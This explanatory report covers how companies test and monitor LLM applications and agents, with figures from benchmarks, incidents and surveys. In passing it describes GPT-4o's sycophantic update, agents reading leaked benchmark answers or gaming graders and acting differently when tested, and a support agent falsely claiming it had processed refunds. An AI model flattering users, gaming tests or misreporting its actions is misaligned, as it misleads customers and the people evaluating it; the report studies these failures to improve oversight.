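One way to limit compounding is to catch an error before the next step builds on it. Dastidar gives a formula for the success rate of a step, p′, when a checker examines each one:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

The checker flags a share c of the wrong steps, and the agent repairs a share r of those. The checker also flags a share f of the correct steps, and the agent damages a share b of those by trying to repair them. Checking helps only if the repairs outweigh the damage.

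The formula comes from a study of Leni's agent by the agent's maker. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, a version in which the model checked its own work scored 89.75%. Adding an independent check raised the score to 91.25%, or six more tasks. In that check, LibreOffice recalculated every spreadsheet formula, and a small model trained for the purpose compared the results with the instructions.

The check never flagged a correct spreadsheet, but it caught only 8 of the 40 wrong ones, and the agent repaired 6 of those 8. An agent with a 95% success rate per step would have a 60% chance of completing a ten-step task. Adding a check this effective at each step would raise that chance to only 65%. If the check caught 80% of the errors and the agent repaired the same share of those caught, the chance would rise to 82%.

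The small model rescued six tasks, but when the large model that had edited the spreadsheets did the comparison instead, still using LibreOffice's results, it rescued only two. Dastidar takes this as evidence that a model is worse at judging its own work than an independent observer is. That is plausible, but a difference of four tasks between single runs could easily be chance. The small model also had special training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of independence and training. Testing a large model from another supplier would help, and Dastidar acknowledges that this test is missing.

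Most of the agent's advantage came from better prompts and software around the model, not from the independent check. The underlying model scored 80.25% with a minimal prompt, and these improvements provided 9.5 of the 11 points gained. The insurer could still add an independent check with little extra work by running its amount-checking program before the agent orders a payment.

### Meeting several requirements at once

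In the study by Liu and colleagues, only two of the eight runs in which agents built database-query systems met all three acceptance criteria. Four runs met the limit on invalid queries, six met the accuracy target and six met the response-time limit, so each criterion was achievable on its own.

Eight runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If they were repeated trials of one agent, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 65%. Liu and colleagues repeated the work with one model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Of six runs, three finished training the system and only one met all the criteria. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed with one harness because its system took 16.2 seconds to respond, over the 15-second limit. With a different harness, the response time fell to 10.8 seconds and the model passed. So results on this test depend on the harness as well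 as the model, and a single pass may be due to luck.

A separate test, before the building stage, measured whether agents could find out what the customer wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro played the customer, using 17 requirements from a real project. The agents began with a vague request and had to ask questions. Across 15 models, the agents correctly recorded 60% of the requirements missing from the opening request, and the best models recorded more than 80%. In 21% of cases where the customer revealed a requirement, the agent left it out of the final document. Even a high-scoring run could omit something important, as when Grok 4.7 recorded 82% of the requirements but left out the limits on response time.

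These percentages are rough because a model graded the results, and people agreed with only 70.6% of the verdicts they checked. The study also covers only one project. A human engineer's system for that project met all three criteria, though the engineer had four months and the agents had hours. The cheapest safeguard for a company using agents this way is probably to have a person read the list of requirements before the agent starts building.

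### When the test is wrong

Public agent benchmarks contain many errors, and a company that builds its own test can easily make the same ones. On WebArena, which has agents do tasks on copies of websites, a model judge accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as a travel time, even though that adds up to 53 minutes and the correct answer was 63.

Mehta describes an audit by Kang and colleagues that found serious faults in most of ten popular benchmarks. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Many of the answer keys were also wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy and made agents look better at judging their own confidence, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is right and confident look overconfident.

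Test answers can also leak to agents. Princeton's researchers found that their own agents could open a file containing the correct GAIA answers, and that some went straight to websites that had the answers. They closed these routes before publishing their final results. Dastidar searched 803 stored GAIA runs for the addresses of such sites and found them in 25. Counting every suspect answer as wrong would lower Leni's score from 75.2% to 70.9%. In December 2025, Princeton removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the examples in the agent's instructions included tasks from the test. Agents may also exploit weaknesses in a grader or behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

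Kang and colleagues proposed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025 in response to such faults. It covers whether an agent can succeed only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, whether a pass means that the agent completed the task, and whether the benchmark's developers disclose known flaws.

The insurer can apply the checklist to its own test by running a few deliberately useless agents. One does nothing, one transfers every claim to a handler, and one pays whatever the customer asks for. If the agent that does nothing passes 30% of the tasks, the insurer should look at what those tasks have in common. They are probably claims that an agent should refuse, in which case the grader also needs to check that the agent told the customer the correct reason.

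## Why do applications fail after passing their tests, and what can monitoring catch?

Even a test without such faults covers only the requests, documents and software the insurer had when it built the test, and all of these change. In VentureBeat's survey, 61% of organisations that test before release had a feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers.

### What changes after release

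Real requests can differ from the test cases. Suppose the insurer's assistant gets 16% of letters about storm damage wrong but only 1% of all others. If one letter in fifteen is about storm damage, it gets 2% of all letters wrong. If a stormy autumn raises that share to one in five, it gets 4% wrong, even though the assistant itself hasn't changed.

The company's own data changes too. The insurer may issue new policy wording, or rename a database field so that the assistant no longer receives the customer's share of the loss. In *From weeks to a day*, Saberidokht explains that at Airbnb each part of a system could look fine by itself while the whole system failed, for example when one step truncated a field the model needed. Her team now runs a small set of realistic requests through the entire production system before each release.

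Suppliers update their models and eventually retire old ones, which forces companies to switch. Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the newer Sonnet 5 over 150 runs. The quality score fell from 90% to 78% on software design tasks, but the completion rate rose from 60% to 100% on upgrades of existing projects. The second result comes from only 15 runs per model, and five of the older model's six failures came from a single project, where it repeatedly used version 1.22.1 instead of the requested 1.22.0. Neither result would help the insurer predict how a new model would change its letters.

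Users adapt to what an application can do. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier. The insurer's customers might learn that the words "sudden and accidental" get a water claim paid, and start using them.

An application can also fail when nothing has changed, because the test measured the wrong thing. That was a large part of OpenAI's problem.

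### OpenAI's over-agreeable update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had run test sets on the update for mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and had checked its safety. In-house experts talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test. The test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' response.

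The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and one of the update's changes was to reward the model for those same ratings in training. A model that had learned to please users was therefore likely to do well on the test. OpenAI had also tested the changes individually, and each had looked beneficial before the company combined them.

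Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend and saw the problem by Sunday. They changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added sycophancy to its release tests. It also committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even if the only evidence is testers' impressions.

That commitment may be hard to keep, because experts probably have vague doubts about many releases that turn out fine. A doubt is more useful if someone turns it into a test. For instance, graders could compare how the old and new versions answer 200 users who are clearly wrong about something.

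### Faults that Anthropic's tests missed

McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's account of the problem, describes three bugs in the systems that run its models. They made some of the models' answers worse in August and September 2025. From 5 August, one bug sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made this far more common on 29 August, and at the peak on 31 August it affected 16% of requests. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made a model discard the most probable token.

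Anthropic's benchmarks and safety tests didn't show the decline. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer can still pass. A rare fault also has little effect on the average failure rate. Suppose 10% of test answers normally fail, and the bug raises this to 60% for the 0.8% of requests it affects. The overall failure rate rises only to 10.4%, and detecting that increase reliably would take about 35,000 test runs. Tests that never run on the faulty servers won't reveal the bug, however often they are repeated.

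Users were better placed to notice the bugs. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, later requests usually went there too, so the same people got one bad answer after another. But the three bugs had different symptoms, which made the complaints hard to interpret. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't connect them with the traffic change it had made that day, and its privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations that users hadn't reported. In its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

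Anthropic responded by adding a check for unexpected characters and more sensitive tests, which it runs continuously on the live systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a critic, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check small pieces of code. His criticism is fair for the third bug, because finding the most probable token has a definite right answer that a program can check.

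The company had another bad spell in spring 2026, this time in its coding product, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- In early March, the company reduced how long the model thinks by default. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much faster answers, but users preferred the better results.
- In late March, a bug made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. The faulty code had passed reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by staff.
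- In April, a new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but one test in a broader set later revealed a 3% drop.

Anthropic had measured the loss from the first change but misjudged how much users would mind. The bug survived partly because it appeared only in old sessions and an unrelated display change usually hid it from staff. Anthropic reversed or fixed all three changes. It now runs a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt, has more of its staff use the same version as customers, and releases risky changes gradually.

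### A supplier's upgrade

Companies that buy their models have less control over such changes. The Executive Brief's *Sonnet 4.5 broke a JSON contract in production* retells the experience of an unnamed team whose internal tool turned plain questions about sales into database requests. The tool produced several hundred reports a month, and the team had upgraded from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7 and then 4.0 without trouble.

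After the upgrade to Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes put the dates and region into a description meant for people instead of the field the software read. Some of these requests ended in a visible error. Others returned sales for all dates or all regions, and a report like that can look normal. The model also sometimes asked the user a question, which the tool couldn't handle.

The prompt had never ruled this out, and no test checked for it because nobody had expected it. Going back to Sonnet 4.0 was also hard. Before switching to Sonnet 4.5, the team had connected new data sources and tested them for use with that model, so it had to retest them all with 4.0. The team now favours checking for a few hundred properties that every output must have, and won't accept a new model whose outputs lack them.

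### Releasing a new version in stages

The insurer can try a new version on real claims through a shadow deployment, in which the old and new versions both draft a letter for each claim but customers receive only the old version's. The insurer can then see whether the new version crashes, responds slowly or costs too much. A program can compare the amounts in all 10,000 pairs of letters, so that handlers read only the pairs whose amounts differ.

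Shadow deployment can't show how customers react to the new version. It can test a chatbot only one reply at a time, because the customer's next message responds to the old version's reply. An agent also needs a stand-in for any tool that changes records, or the insurer would pay claims twice.

Replaying past cases has the same limits but is quicker. Fin's *why not just ship it* describes how the company, which makes a customer service agent, replays a few thousand old conversations to see what a change would have done. When Fin gave the agent more context, it began telling customers that it had processed their refunds, which it had no way to do. A model judge showed a large increase in invented statements, so Fin blocked the release and spent about two months on a better version. The podcast The Experimentation Edge describes the same change as making the agent more helpful, so a comparison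 of helpfulness alone might well have favoured it.

The next stage is a canary release, which gives the new version to a small share of users. This limits the harm from a bad version and reveals large faults, but smaller faults are hard to detect in a small sample. If the insurer uses the new version for 1% of its letters, that is 100 letters a month. Handlers would expect to find two errors at a 2% error rate and four at 4%, so they could easily mistake one rate for the other.

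DoorDash, a food delivery company, used to release changes to its support chatbots to about 1% of users and have staff read the transcripts. *Inside DoorDash’s one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026) reports that this worked while releases were infrequent. The company now tests with simulated customers first. In one case, DoorDash reports, changes that reduced invented statements by 90% in simulation had a similar effect on live traffic. This was one of the company's largest improvements, however, and simulation may be less reliable for small ones.

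A randomised comparison, or A/B test, gives the best evidence that a new version caused a difference. The insurer assigns each claim to the old or new version at random, so a storm affects both groups about equally. But to tell a 2% error rate from a 4% one, handlers would have to grade about 900 letters from each version, which would take 150 hours in total.

Comparing outcomes that the insurer already records, such as complaints, takes much less work. With 5,000 letters from each version, the insurer would normally notice if the complaint rate was about 1.6% instead of 1%, but it would miss errors that nobody complains about.

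*From evals to experiments* (Lucht, 2025) recommends choosing a primary measure, such as revenue or the refund rate, and adding "guardrail" measures to catch side effects, such as customers who don't come back. Randomised tests can also produce results that few people would predict. At Fin, which runs up to two dozen at once, making the agent slower improved every measure.

Some companies hope to replace users with a model that predicts how users would respond. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* tried this on thousands of past tests of news headlines, using GPT-4o mini to predict how often readers would click. The raw predictions were biased as well as noisy, and averaging more of them doesn't remove the bias.

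### Noticing a rise in errors

Once a version is in full use, the insurer has to watch for changes. Suppose 2% of its letters are wrong and it wants to notice a rise to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. The number of letters that handlers must check is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390

Checking 390 letters a month takes about 33 hours. Handlers would expect to find about 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and the insurer would investigate if they found 13 or more. Each month at the higher rate adds 200 wrong letters and 400 hours of work, so the checking is worth the time. Checking only 100 letters would mostly reveal larger jumps in the error rate.

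If the insurer looks at the results only once a month, a serious fault can go unnoticed for weeks. Running the same 5% test every week instead would cause two or three false alarms a year and require four times as much checking. A better method is a cumulative sum, which factories use to monitor production. It starts at zero and changes with each letter that a handler checks:

new total = max(0, old total − 0.029 + 1 if the letter is wrong)

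The 0.029 lies between the two error rates, so the total tends to stay low when 2% of letters are wrong and to climb when 4% are. If the insurer investigates when the total reaches 5, it will notice a rise to 4% after about 350 letters on average, and a jump to 10% after about 70. At 13 letters a day, it would typically notice the jump to 10% in less than a week. False alarms would occur about once in 6,000 letters.

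Sampling by risk can reduce the work further. Suppose payments make up 80% of the letters and 1.5% of them are wrong, while 4% of refusals are wrong. That gives the same 2% overall. The overall rate would reach 4% if either type got worse as follows:

| What gets worse | Letters to check | Number needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either type | Random sample of all letters | 390 | 33 |
| Refusals, from 4% to 14% | Refusals only | about 40 | 3 |
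| Payments, from 1.5% to 4% | Payments only | about 210 | 18 |

Checking 40 refusals and 210 payments takes 21 hours and would catch either change. However, two separate tests create two chances of a false alarm, and a smaller rise in errors across both types at once would be harder to detect than with 390 random letters. If the insurer checked only the refusals because they are riskier, it would never notice that the payments had got worse.

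A model judge can also monitor quality, even if its score needs correcting. If handlers already check every letter the judge fails, counting their corrections takes no extra work. With the judge described earlier, which catches 70% of bad letters, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% would increase corrections from about 140 letters a month to 280. But if the judge passes all of the new errors, corrections stay at 140, so handlers still need to sample the passed letters.

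The judge's verdicts also vary. Saberidokht reports that at Airbnb the same judge's score moved by about one percentage point between runs on identical data, while the team was looking for improvements of only one to three points. The insurer can regularly have its judge rescore the same 200 old letters, and any change in their score comes from the judge rather than the assistant.

Simple programs can check every letter instead of a sample. Commey recommends running the same checks in live use as in testing, such as whether an answer cites its sources, and investigating when the results diverge. A check like this would have detected Thai characters in English answers immediately. But such checks find only the faults that someone thought to look for, and general measures may not catch the rest. In Pandey's study of agents, described in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), no standard measure detected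 more than two of seven types of failure. In one case, accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% while the variety of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

### Ratings, complaints and later outcomes

User ratings are easy to collect, but they measure satisfaction, which can rise as accuracy falls. Suppose 90% of customers who receive a payment rate their letter as good, and 20% of those who are refused do. With 8,000 payments and 2,000 refusals, 76% of the ratings are good. A new version pays 200 claims that the insurer should have refused. The error rate rises by two percentage points, but the share of good ratings also rises, to 77.4%, so an A/B test based on ratings would lead the insurer to choose the worse version.

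The few customers who leave ratings may not be typical, and they rate too early to reflect what happens next. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI admitting that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" in the GPT-4o update. Lucht classes customer satisfaction as a source of new ideas rather than a measure for deciding tests, and this seems right for the insurer too.

Complaints are more informative, because customers often explain what went wrong. They can reveal faults nobody thought to test for, as they did at Anthropic. A single complaint about a letter with the wrong policy might reveal hundreds of similar letters. But the number of complaints also depends on the weather, the news and how easy it is to complain, so a rise is a reason to read letters, not a measure of the error rate.

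Later outcomes are the most convincing evidence, but they take the longest to arrive. Suppose one wrong letter in five leads to a successful appeal three months later. If the error rate rose from 2% to 4%, successful appeals would double from 40 to 80 a month. The insurer would easily notice the increase, but by then it would have sent 600 more wrong letters than usual. Customers who received too much money wouldn't appeal, so the insurer has to audit a sample of payments to find overpayments.

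### When to roll back

If errors rise soon after the insurer changes something, it should usually restore the previous version before looking for the cause. At a 4% error rate instead of 2%, each day of delay adds about 13 hours of work. An unnecessary rollback only means going without the new version's improvements for a few days. So it makes sense to roll back on weaker evidence than the insurer would want before a release. For a severe error, such as including one customer's medical details in another's letter, a single confirmed case should be enough.

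This is easier to do quickly if someone has set the limits in advance. Airbnb releases small model repairs to a fraction of its traffic and reverses them automatically if they cause problems. The insurer could do the same for faults that a program can detect, such as missing amounts, and name a manager who can stop the assistant for other reasons.

The insurer can roll back only if the old version still works, so it should keep the old prompt, search settings and model available, and run its tests on both versions when it adds a new type of policy. It can't roll back to a model the supplier has retired, so it should test the replacement well before the retirement date.

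A rollback also doesn't help when the cause lies outside the application. If the storm doubled the error rate, the previous version would do just as badly. The insurer should send storm claims to handlers until it has improved the assistant. It doesn't need to review every letter, because that saves time only once the overall error rate reaches 4.6%, and the rate is still 4%.

### Adding failures to the test set

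Each confirmed failure should become a test case. The insurer saves the claim file, the policy version and the instructions the assistant had at the time, removes personal details and writes down what the letter should have contained. It then runs the faulty assistant on the case several times to confirm that it reproduces the failure, since a case the faulty assistant always passes can't show whether a repair worked.

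One case is rarely enough to test a repair. If the assistant overlooked a policy amendment, the insurer needs to test claims with several different amendments and some with none. Otherwise, the repair may work only for one customer's letter. If the failure revealed a missing criterion, as happened at OpenAI, the insurer should also regrade some older cases.

These cases should be kept separate from the random sample used to estimate the error rate. Saberidokht's team combines the two kinds in its final check before a release. It samples requests roughly in proportion to real traffic, then adds extra examples of rare languages and unusual inputs, along with cases from past incidents. The team keeps the set small enough to run on every version it considers releasing.

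## How mature are the evaluation and monitoring tools?

The insurer could store traces in a database, keep its test cases in a spreadsheet and write scripts to run them. It can also buy products that do this and more. Most combine several of these functions:

- recording traces
- running test sets and comparing versions
- supplying model judges, with ready-made prompts for qualities such as faithfulness
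- organising human grading, by giving reviewers a queue of outputs and storing their verdicts
- blocking bad output before it reaches the user, with filters called guardrails
- raising alerts when a measure such as the error rate crosses a limit

Vendors often call recording and alerting "observability", meaning that a company can see what its application is doing while it runs.

### One bad letter

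Suppose a customer files an insurance claim for a shed damaged in a storm. The policy excludes sheds, but an amendment from March covers them. The assistant retrieves the policy but not the amendment, and drafts a refusal that quotes the exclusion correctly.

The tracing tool records the search, the documents it returned, the prompt, the draft, the time taken and the cost. The guardrail confirms that the policy number belongs to the customer and lets the letter through. A model judge passes the letter because it agrees with the documents the assistant fetched. The judge might have failed the letter if it had been given the customer's whole file, but a person has to decide what to give it. No alert goes off because nothing crashed and the draft took no longer than usual.

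Three weeks later, the customer complains. A handler reads the file and decides that the refusal was wrong. The trace is now useful because it shows that the search never returned the amendment, but a developer still has to find out why. The amendment may be missing from the document store, filed under the wrong policy number or ranked too low by the search.

The tool can turn the trace into a test case, but a handler has to write the reference answer. After the repair, the tool reruns the test set and a manager decides whether the score is good enough. A search of the stored traces might find 60 other refusals about sheds. The manager has to decide whether to reopen those claims, including the ones from customers who never complained.

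### Recording has spread faster than testing

Most figures on the use of these tools come from companies that sell them. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports on 1,340 responses to a public survey in late 2025. While 89% of respondents had some form of observability, only 52% ran offline evaluations and 37% ran online ones. About 32% named quality as the main barrier to putting agents into use, and 20% named slow responses.

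| | All respondents | Those with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some observability | 89% | 94% |
| Traces of individual steps | 62% | 71.5% |
| Online evaluation | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation at all | 29.5% | 22.8% |

So nearly a quarter of the respondents with live agents did no evaluation. The sample is far from typical, because 63% of respondents worked in technology and 49% worked at companies with fewer than 100 people. But the 52% is close to the share that Dai and colleagues found among open-source agent projects.

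In the survey behind Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), only 95 of 1,837 respondents (5%) had agents in live use, compared with 57% in LangChain's survey three months later. Agents can't have spread that fast, so the two companies must have surveyed very different people or used very different definitions. Of Cleanlab's 95, fewer than one in three were satisfied with their observability and guardrail tools.

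Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring for data and AI, surveyed 260 people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. *New Monte Carlo Research* (Sekuj, 2026) reports that only 47% of the engineers and architects could easily trace a failure from end to end. More of them learned of problems from customer complaints (52%) or manual work (42%) than from any automatic detection.

Datadog, which also sells monitoring, analysed usage records from more than a thousand customers' applications for its *State of AI Engineering*. Such records are better evidence than opinion. In February 2026, 5% of calls to models returned an error, and 60% of those errors came from rate limits, the caps that suppliers place on usage. In March, 2% of calls returned an error, and rate limits caused almost a third of those errors.

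Datadog describes insufficient capacity as the main way these applications fail in production, but its data include only failures that a computer can detect. The call that produced the letter about the shed ran without error, so Datadog's data would count it as a success. Whiting (2026), in *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance Tools Of 2026 (So Far)*, similarly describes ordinary monitoring as relatively mature but designed to warn of slow applications, failing servers and overloaded networks.

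### Can a company take its records elsewhere?

In Cleanlab's survey, 70% of regulated companies rebuilt the software around their agents at least every three months. Companies that change products this often need their old traces to stay readable. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for software records, is developing conventions for generative AI. The conventions give standard names to details such as the model, the number of tokens and each tool call, so one product can read traces recorded by another.

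The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions aren't finished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 so that they could be developed independently. As of 21 August, they still had the status "Development" and no official release. A version history by Greptime (2026) shows that version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's supplier, so a chart using the old name would have missed calls recorded under the new one. Later changes were mostly additions, including a standard record for document searches.

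Someone also has to connect each agent framework to the conventions and update that connection as the framework changes. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), this takes substantial engineering time for every new framework. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of the work while engineers review the plan and the code.

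Two products can both follow the conventions and still record very different amounts, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes it optional to record what users wrote and what the model answered. There are good privacy reasons for this, since the insurer's traces would contain medical details. But a trace without the text of the letter or the fetched documents would be little help with the shed claim.

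These conventions cover what an application emits as it runs, so they leave out test sets. Version 1.38 added a standard record for an evaluation's result, but a score is useless in a new product without the cases and criteria used to produce it. The insurer's claim files and reference answers are easy to export as ordinary files. Its judges, simulated customers and imitation payment tools are harder to move because they depend on the software that runs them. It makes sense for the insurer to keep its own copy of the test cases, the rubric and every verdict its handlers give.

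### Ready-made detectors

Many products include a hallucination detector, which flags statements that the source documents contradict or don't support. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested six such detectors. They measured performance with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector's F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are bad, and recall, the share of bad answers that it flags. On a benchmark whose creators told a model to write false answers, the best detector had an F1 of 0.996. No detector reached 0.70 on any of three collections of errors that models made naturally. A vendor's detector may therefore score high only because it was tested on artificial errors.

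The detectors did worse on long documents. An ordinary model judge scored 0.71 when the source had fewer than 1,000 characters and 0.62 when it had more than 5,000. A small model trained for the task fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Five thousand characters is only about two pages, and most claim files are longer than that.

Across all lengths, the judge had a recall of 82% and a precision of 60% on the researchers' new collection, where 35% of answers contained an error, so it must have flagged about 29% of the good answers. If it did equally well on the insurer's 10,000 letters, of which 2% are wrong, it would flag 164 of the 200 bad letters and about 2,850 good ones. Only one flagged letter in 18 (5.4%) would be wrong. Having handlers check the flagged letters would still save slightly more time than it took, because review saves time when more than 4.6% of the letters checked are wrong. But the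 judge would be far too imprecise to use as a guardrail that blocks letters automatically, and a simple rule, such as the policy-number check, is much safer for that.

The judge in this test was an old model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, and newer ones would probably do better. The task was also hard for people. Individual trained annotators were right about 77% of the time, hardly more than the judge's 75%, so the researchers combined several people's verdicts.

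A judge's score also depends on whether people or a model labeled the test data. When the researchers used labels from a model instead of people, the F1 of a judge with a few worked examples in its prompt rose from 0.69 to 0.93. The score rose because the judge's answers matched the other model's labels more closely than the human labels, not because the judge had improved.

Detecting a failed agent run is difficult for similar reasons. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied runs of τ-bench's customer service tasks in which the agent failed without any error message. They set their monitor to wrongly flag 10% of successful runs. At that setting, only 25% of its alerts would be right if 5% of runs failed, and only 6% if 1% failed. Engineers would soon ignore these alerts. But if the monitor did as well on the insurer's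 letters, checking the flagged ones would be worthwhile even if only 6% of the alerts were right. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the monitor to rank runs for human review.

The strongest signal came from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Companies that rent a model over the internet normally can't see these. Comparing the text of each run with that of successful runs worked barely better than chance, and a small model used as a judge classified 99% of runs as failures.

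*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested detectors on τ-bench runs. Given one failed run and one successful run, the best detector rated the failed one more suspicious about two times in three, while guessing would be right half the time. On a set of coding tasks, the best detector was right 85% of the time. So the insurer can't assume that a detector that works on coding tasks will work for customer service.

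### Finding the step that went wrong

To find out why a run failed, some tools have a model read the trace and identify the step responsible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who collected failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The best automatic method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time.

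Part of the problem was that those logs recorded each agent's outputs but not its inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, recorded both for 220 failures in three agent systems. With complete traces, the main method they tested correctly identified the component responsible for the failure 65.9% of the time and the responsible step 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs, step accuracy fell to 19%. Rerunning the agent from the suspected step, to test whether a change there would have helped, raised step accuracy to 33.3%.

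Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because the method was also given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, it identified the right step from the complete traces only 26.1% of the time. The experts who labelled the failures also disagreed fairly often at first, so some failures may not have a single obvious cause.

Zhao and colleagues tested methods on 126 failures from the 2025 collection, and the best one found the right step in 45% of them. They left out 58 runs with a different format and length, so the 45% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 14.2%.

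High scores can also be misleading for tools that claim to find the cause of an agent's failure. Naagarajan and Streif found that on some test sets, a rule that reads nothing and always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time. Agents in these sets usually failed by giving up, and the answer key then lists the point where they stopped. The researchers also replayed 596 failures and found only 66 (11%) with a step after which success was no longer possible. Before buying such a tool, a company should ask how much better it does than always naming the last step.

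*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) is the most useful study for deciding what to record. It uses deliberately created failures much like the one with the shed. An early step chose the wrong record, later steps processed it without any error, and a final check revealed the mismatch. Five leading models then had to find the original mistake. With the full trace, they found it between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the model. With only the fields that had a direct equivalent in OpenTelemetry's format, they still detected nearly every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time.

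The faults were artificial. The researchers also chose the OpenTelemetry fields conservatively, so a company that records more would do better. Detection was unusually easy because the trace included a final check, which the shed letter did not have. But when the researchers removed the content of the agent's decisions, such as which record it had selected, no model found the origin of any fault. The insurer should therefore record which version of which document the assistant chose, not just that it ran a search.

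Zhu and Pu also gave the models traces that fitted two possible causes equally well. Two of the five models named a single cause every time, even though they were told to answer only if the evidence was sufficient. A developer should treat a tool's confident diagnosis as a suggestion and confirm it by making the change and rerunning the case.

### Who owns the tools?

Several evaluation companies have recently been sold. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for security problems and other faults. OpenAI plans to build it into Frontier, its platform for running agents at companies. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promise in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the software will remain open source. They report that more than 350,000 developers have used it, including teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest US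 companies.

In August, the monitoring company Dynatrace agreed to buy Arize, which makes tools for tracing and evaluating AI applications, for $915 million in cash and shares. Its chief executive called the market opportunity "enormous" (Whiting, 2026, *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*). Dynatrace had completed the purchase by early October (Daws, 2026, *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*). In September, Beacon bought Haize Labs, which tests AI for weaknesses. According to *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (Dina, 2026), Beacon will use Haize Labs' work at 45 software companies.

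The buyers expect to gain from combining products. OpenAI wants its customers to find security problems earlier in development and to have test records for regulators. Dynatrace aims to connect Arize's evaluations with its own monitoring of applications, infrastructure and business results, according to Mergers & Acquisitions' *Dynatrace Purchases Arize for $915M* (2026). This could save the insurer some work when it looks for the cause of a problem. If the quality of its letters fell at 10:00 and the same screen showed that someone had moved the policy database at 9:55, a developer would know to check the database first.

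OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it sells models and now owns Promptfoo, a tool that customers may use to judge them. It could be slower to support a rival's new model, or choose default tests on which its own models do well. It might do neither, since a tool that missed faults would embarrass OpenAI when its customers' agents failed. Promptfoo's open code gives outsiders some protection, because they can inspect how it grades. Dynatrace has less of a conflict because it doesn't sell language models.

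A model used as a judge can also favour its own family's output, whoever owns the software, although the evidence on this is mixed. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared three commercial products that answer questions from documents, and every available judge shared a model family with one of them. The study measured the resulting bias and corrected it with a majority vote among judges from different families. Many companies could do the same, since more than 70% of the organisations in Datadog's data already use at least three models. But Zhao and colleagues warn that even models from different suppliers may agree because they share preferences.

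The insurer can use its supplier's tools for everyday development with little risk, and benefit from the integration. For a decision that affects the supplier's sales, such as whether to switch to a rival's model, it should use a judge from a third company and have handlers grade a sample of outputs from both models.

### What a better product could fix

Many of the current gaps are engineering problems. Suppliers can agree on stable field names, record the inputs to every step and link each decision to the document it was based on. They can also make it easier to stop a faulty agent. Among the engineers and architects in Monte Carlo's survey who said their organisation had deployed agents too early, 36% couldn't disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes.

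Even perfect tools can't close the results-actionability gap for an insurer that hasn't set a threshold or defined an acceptable letter. Only 46% of the engineers and architects in Monte Carlo's survey said their organisation had written, agreed criteria for when an agent is ready for use. Among leaders the figure was 58%, which suggests that some of the criteria leaders had in mind never reached the people building the agents.

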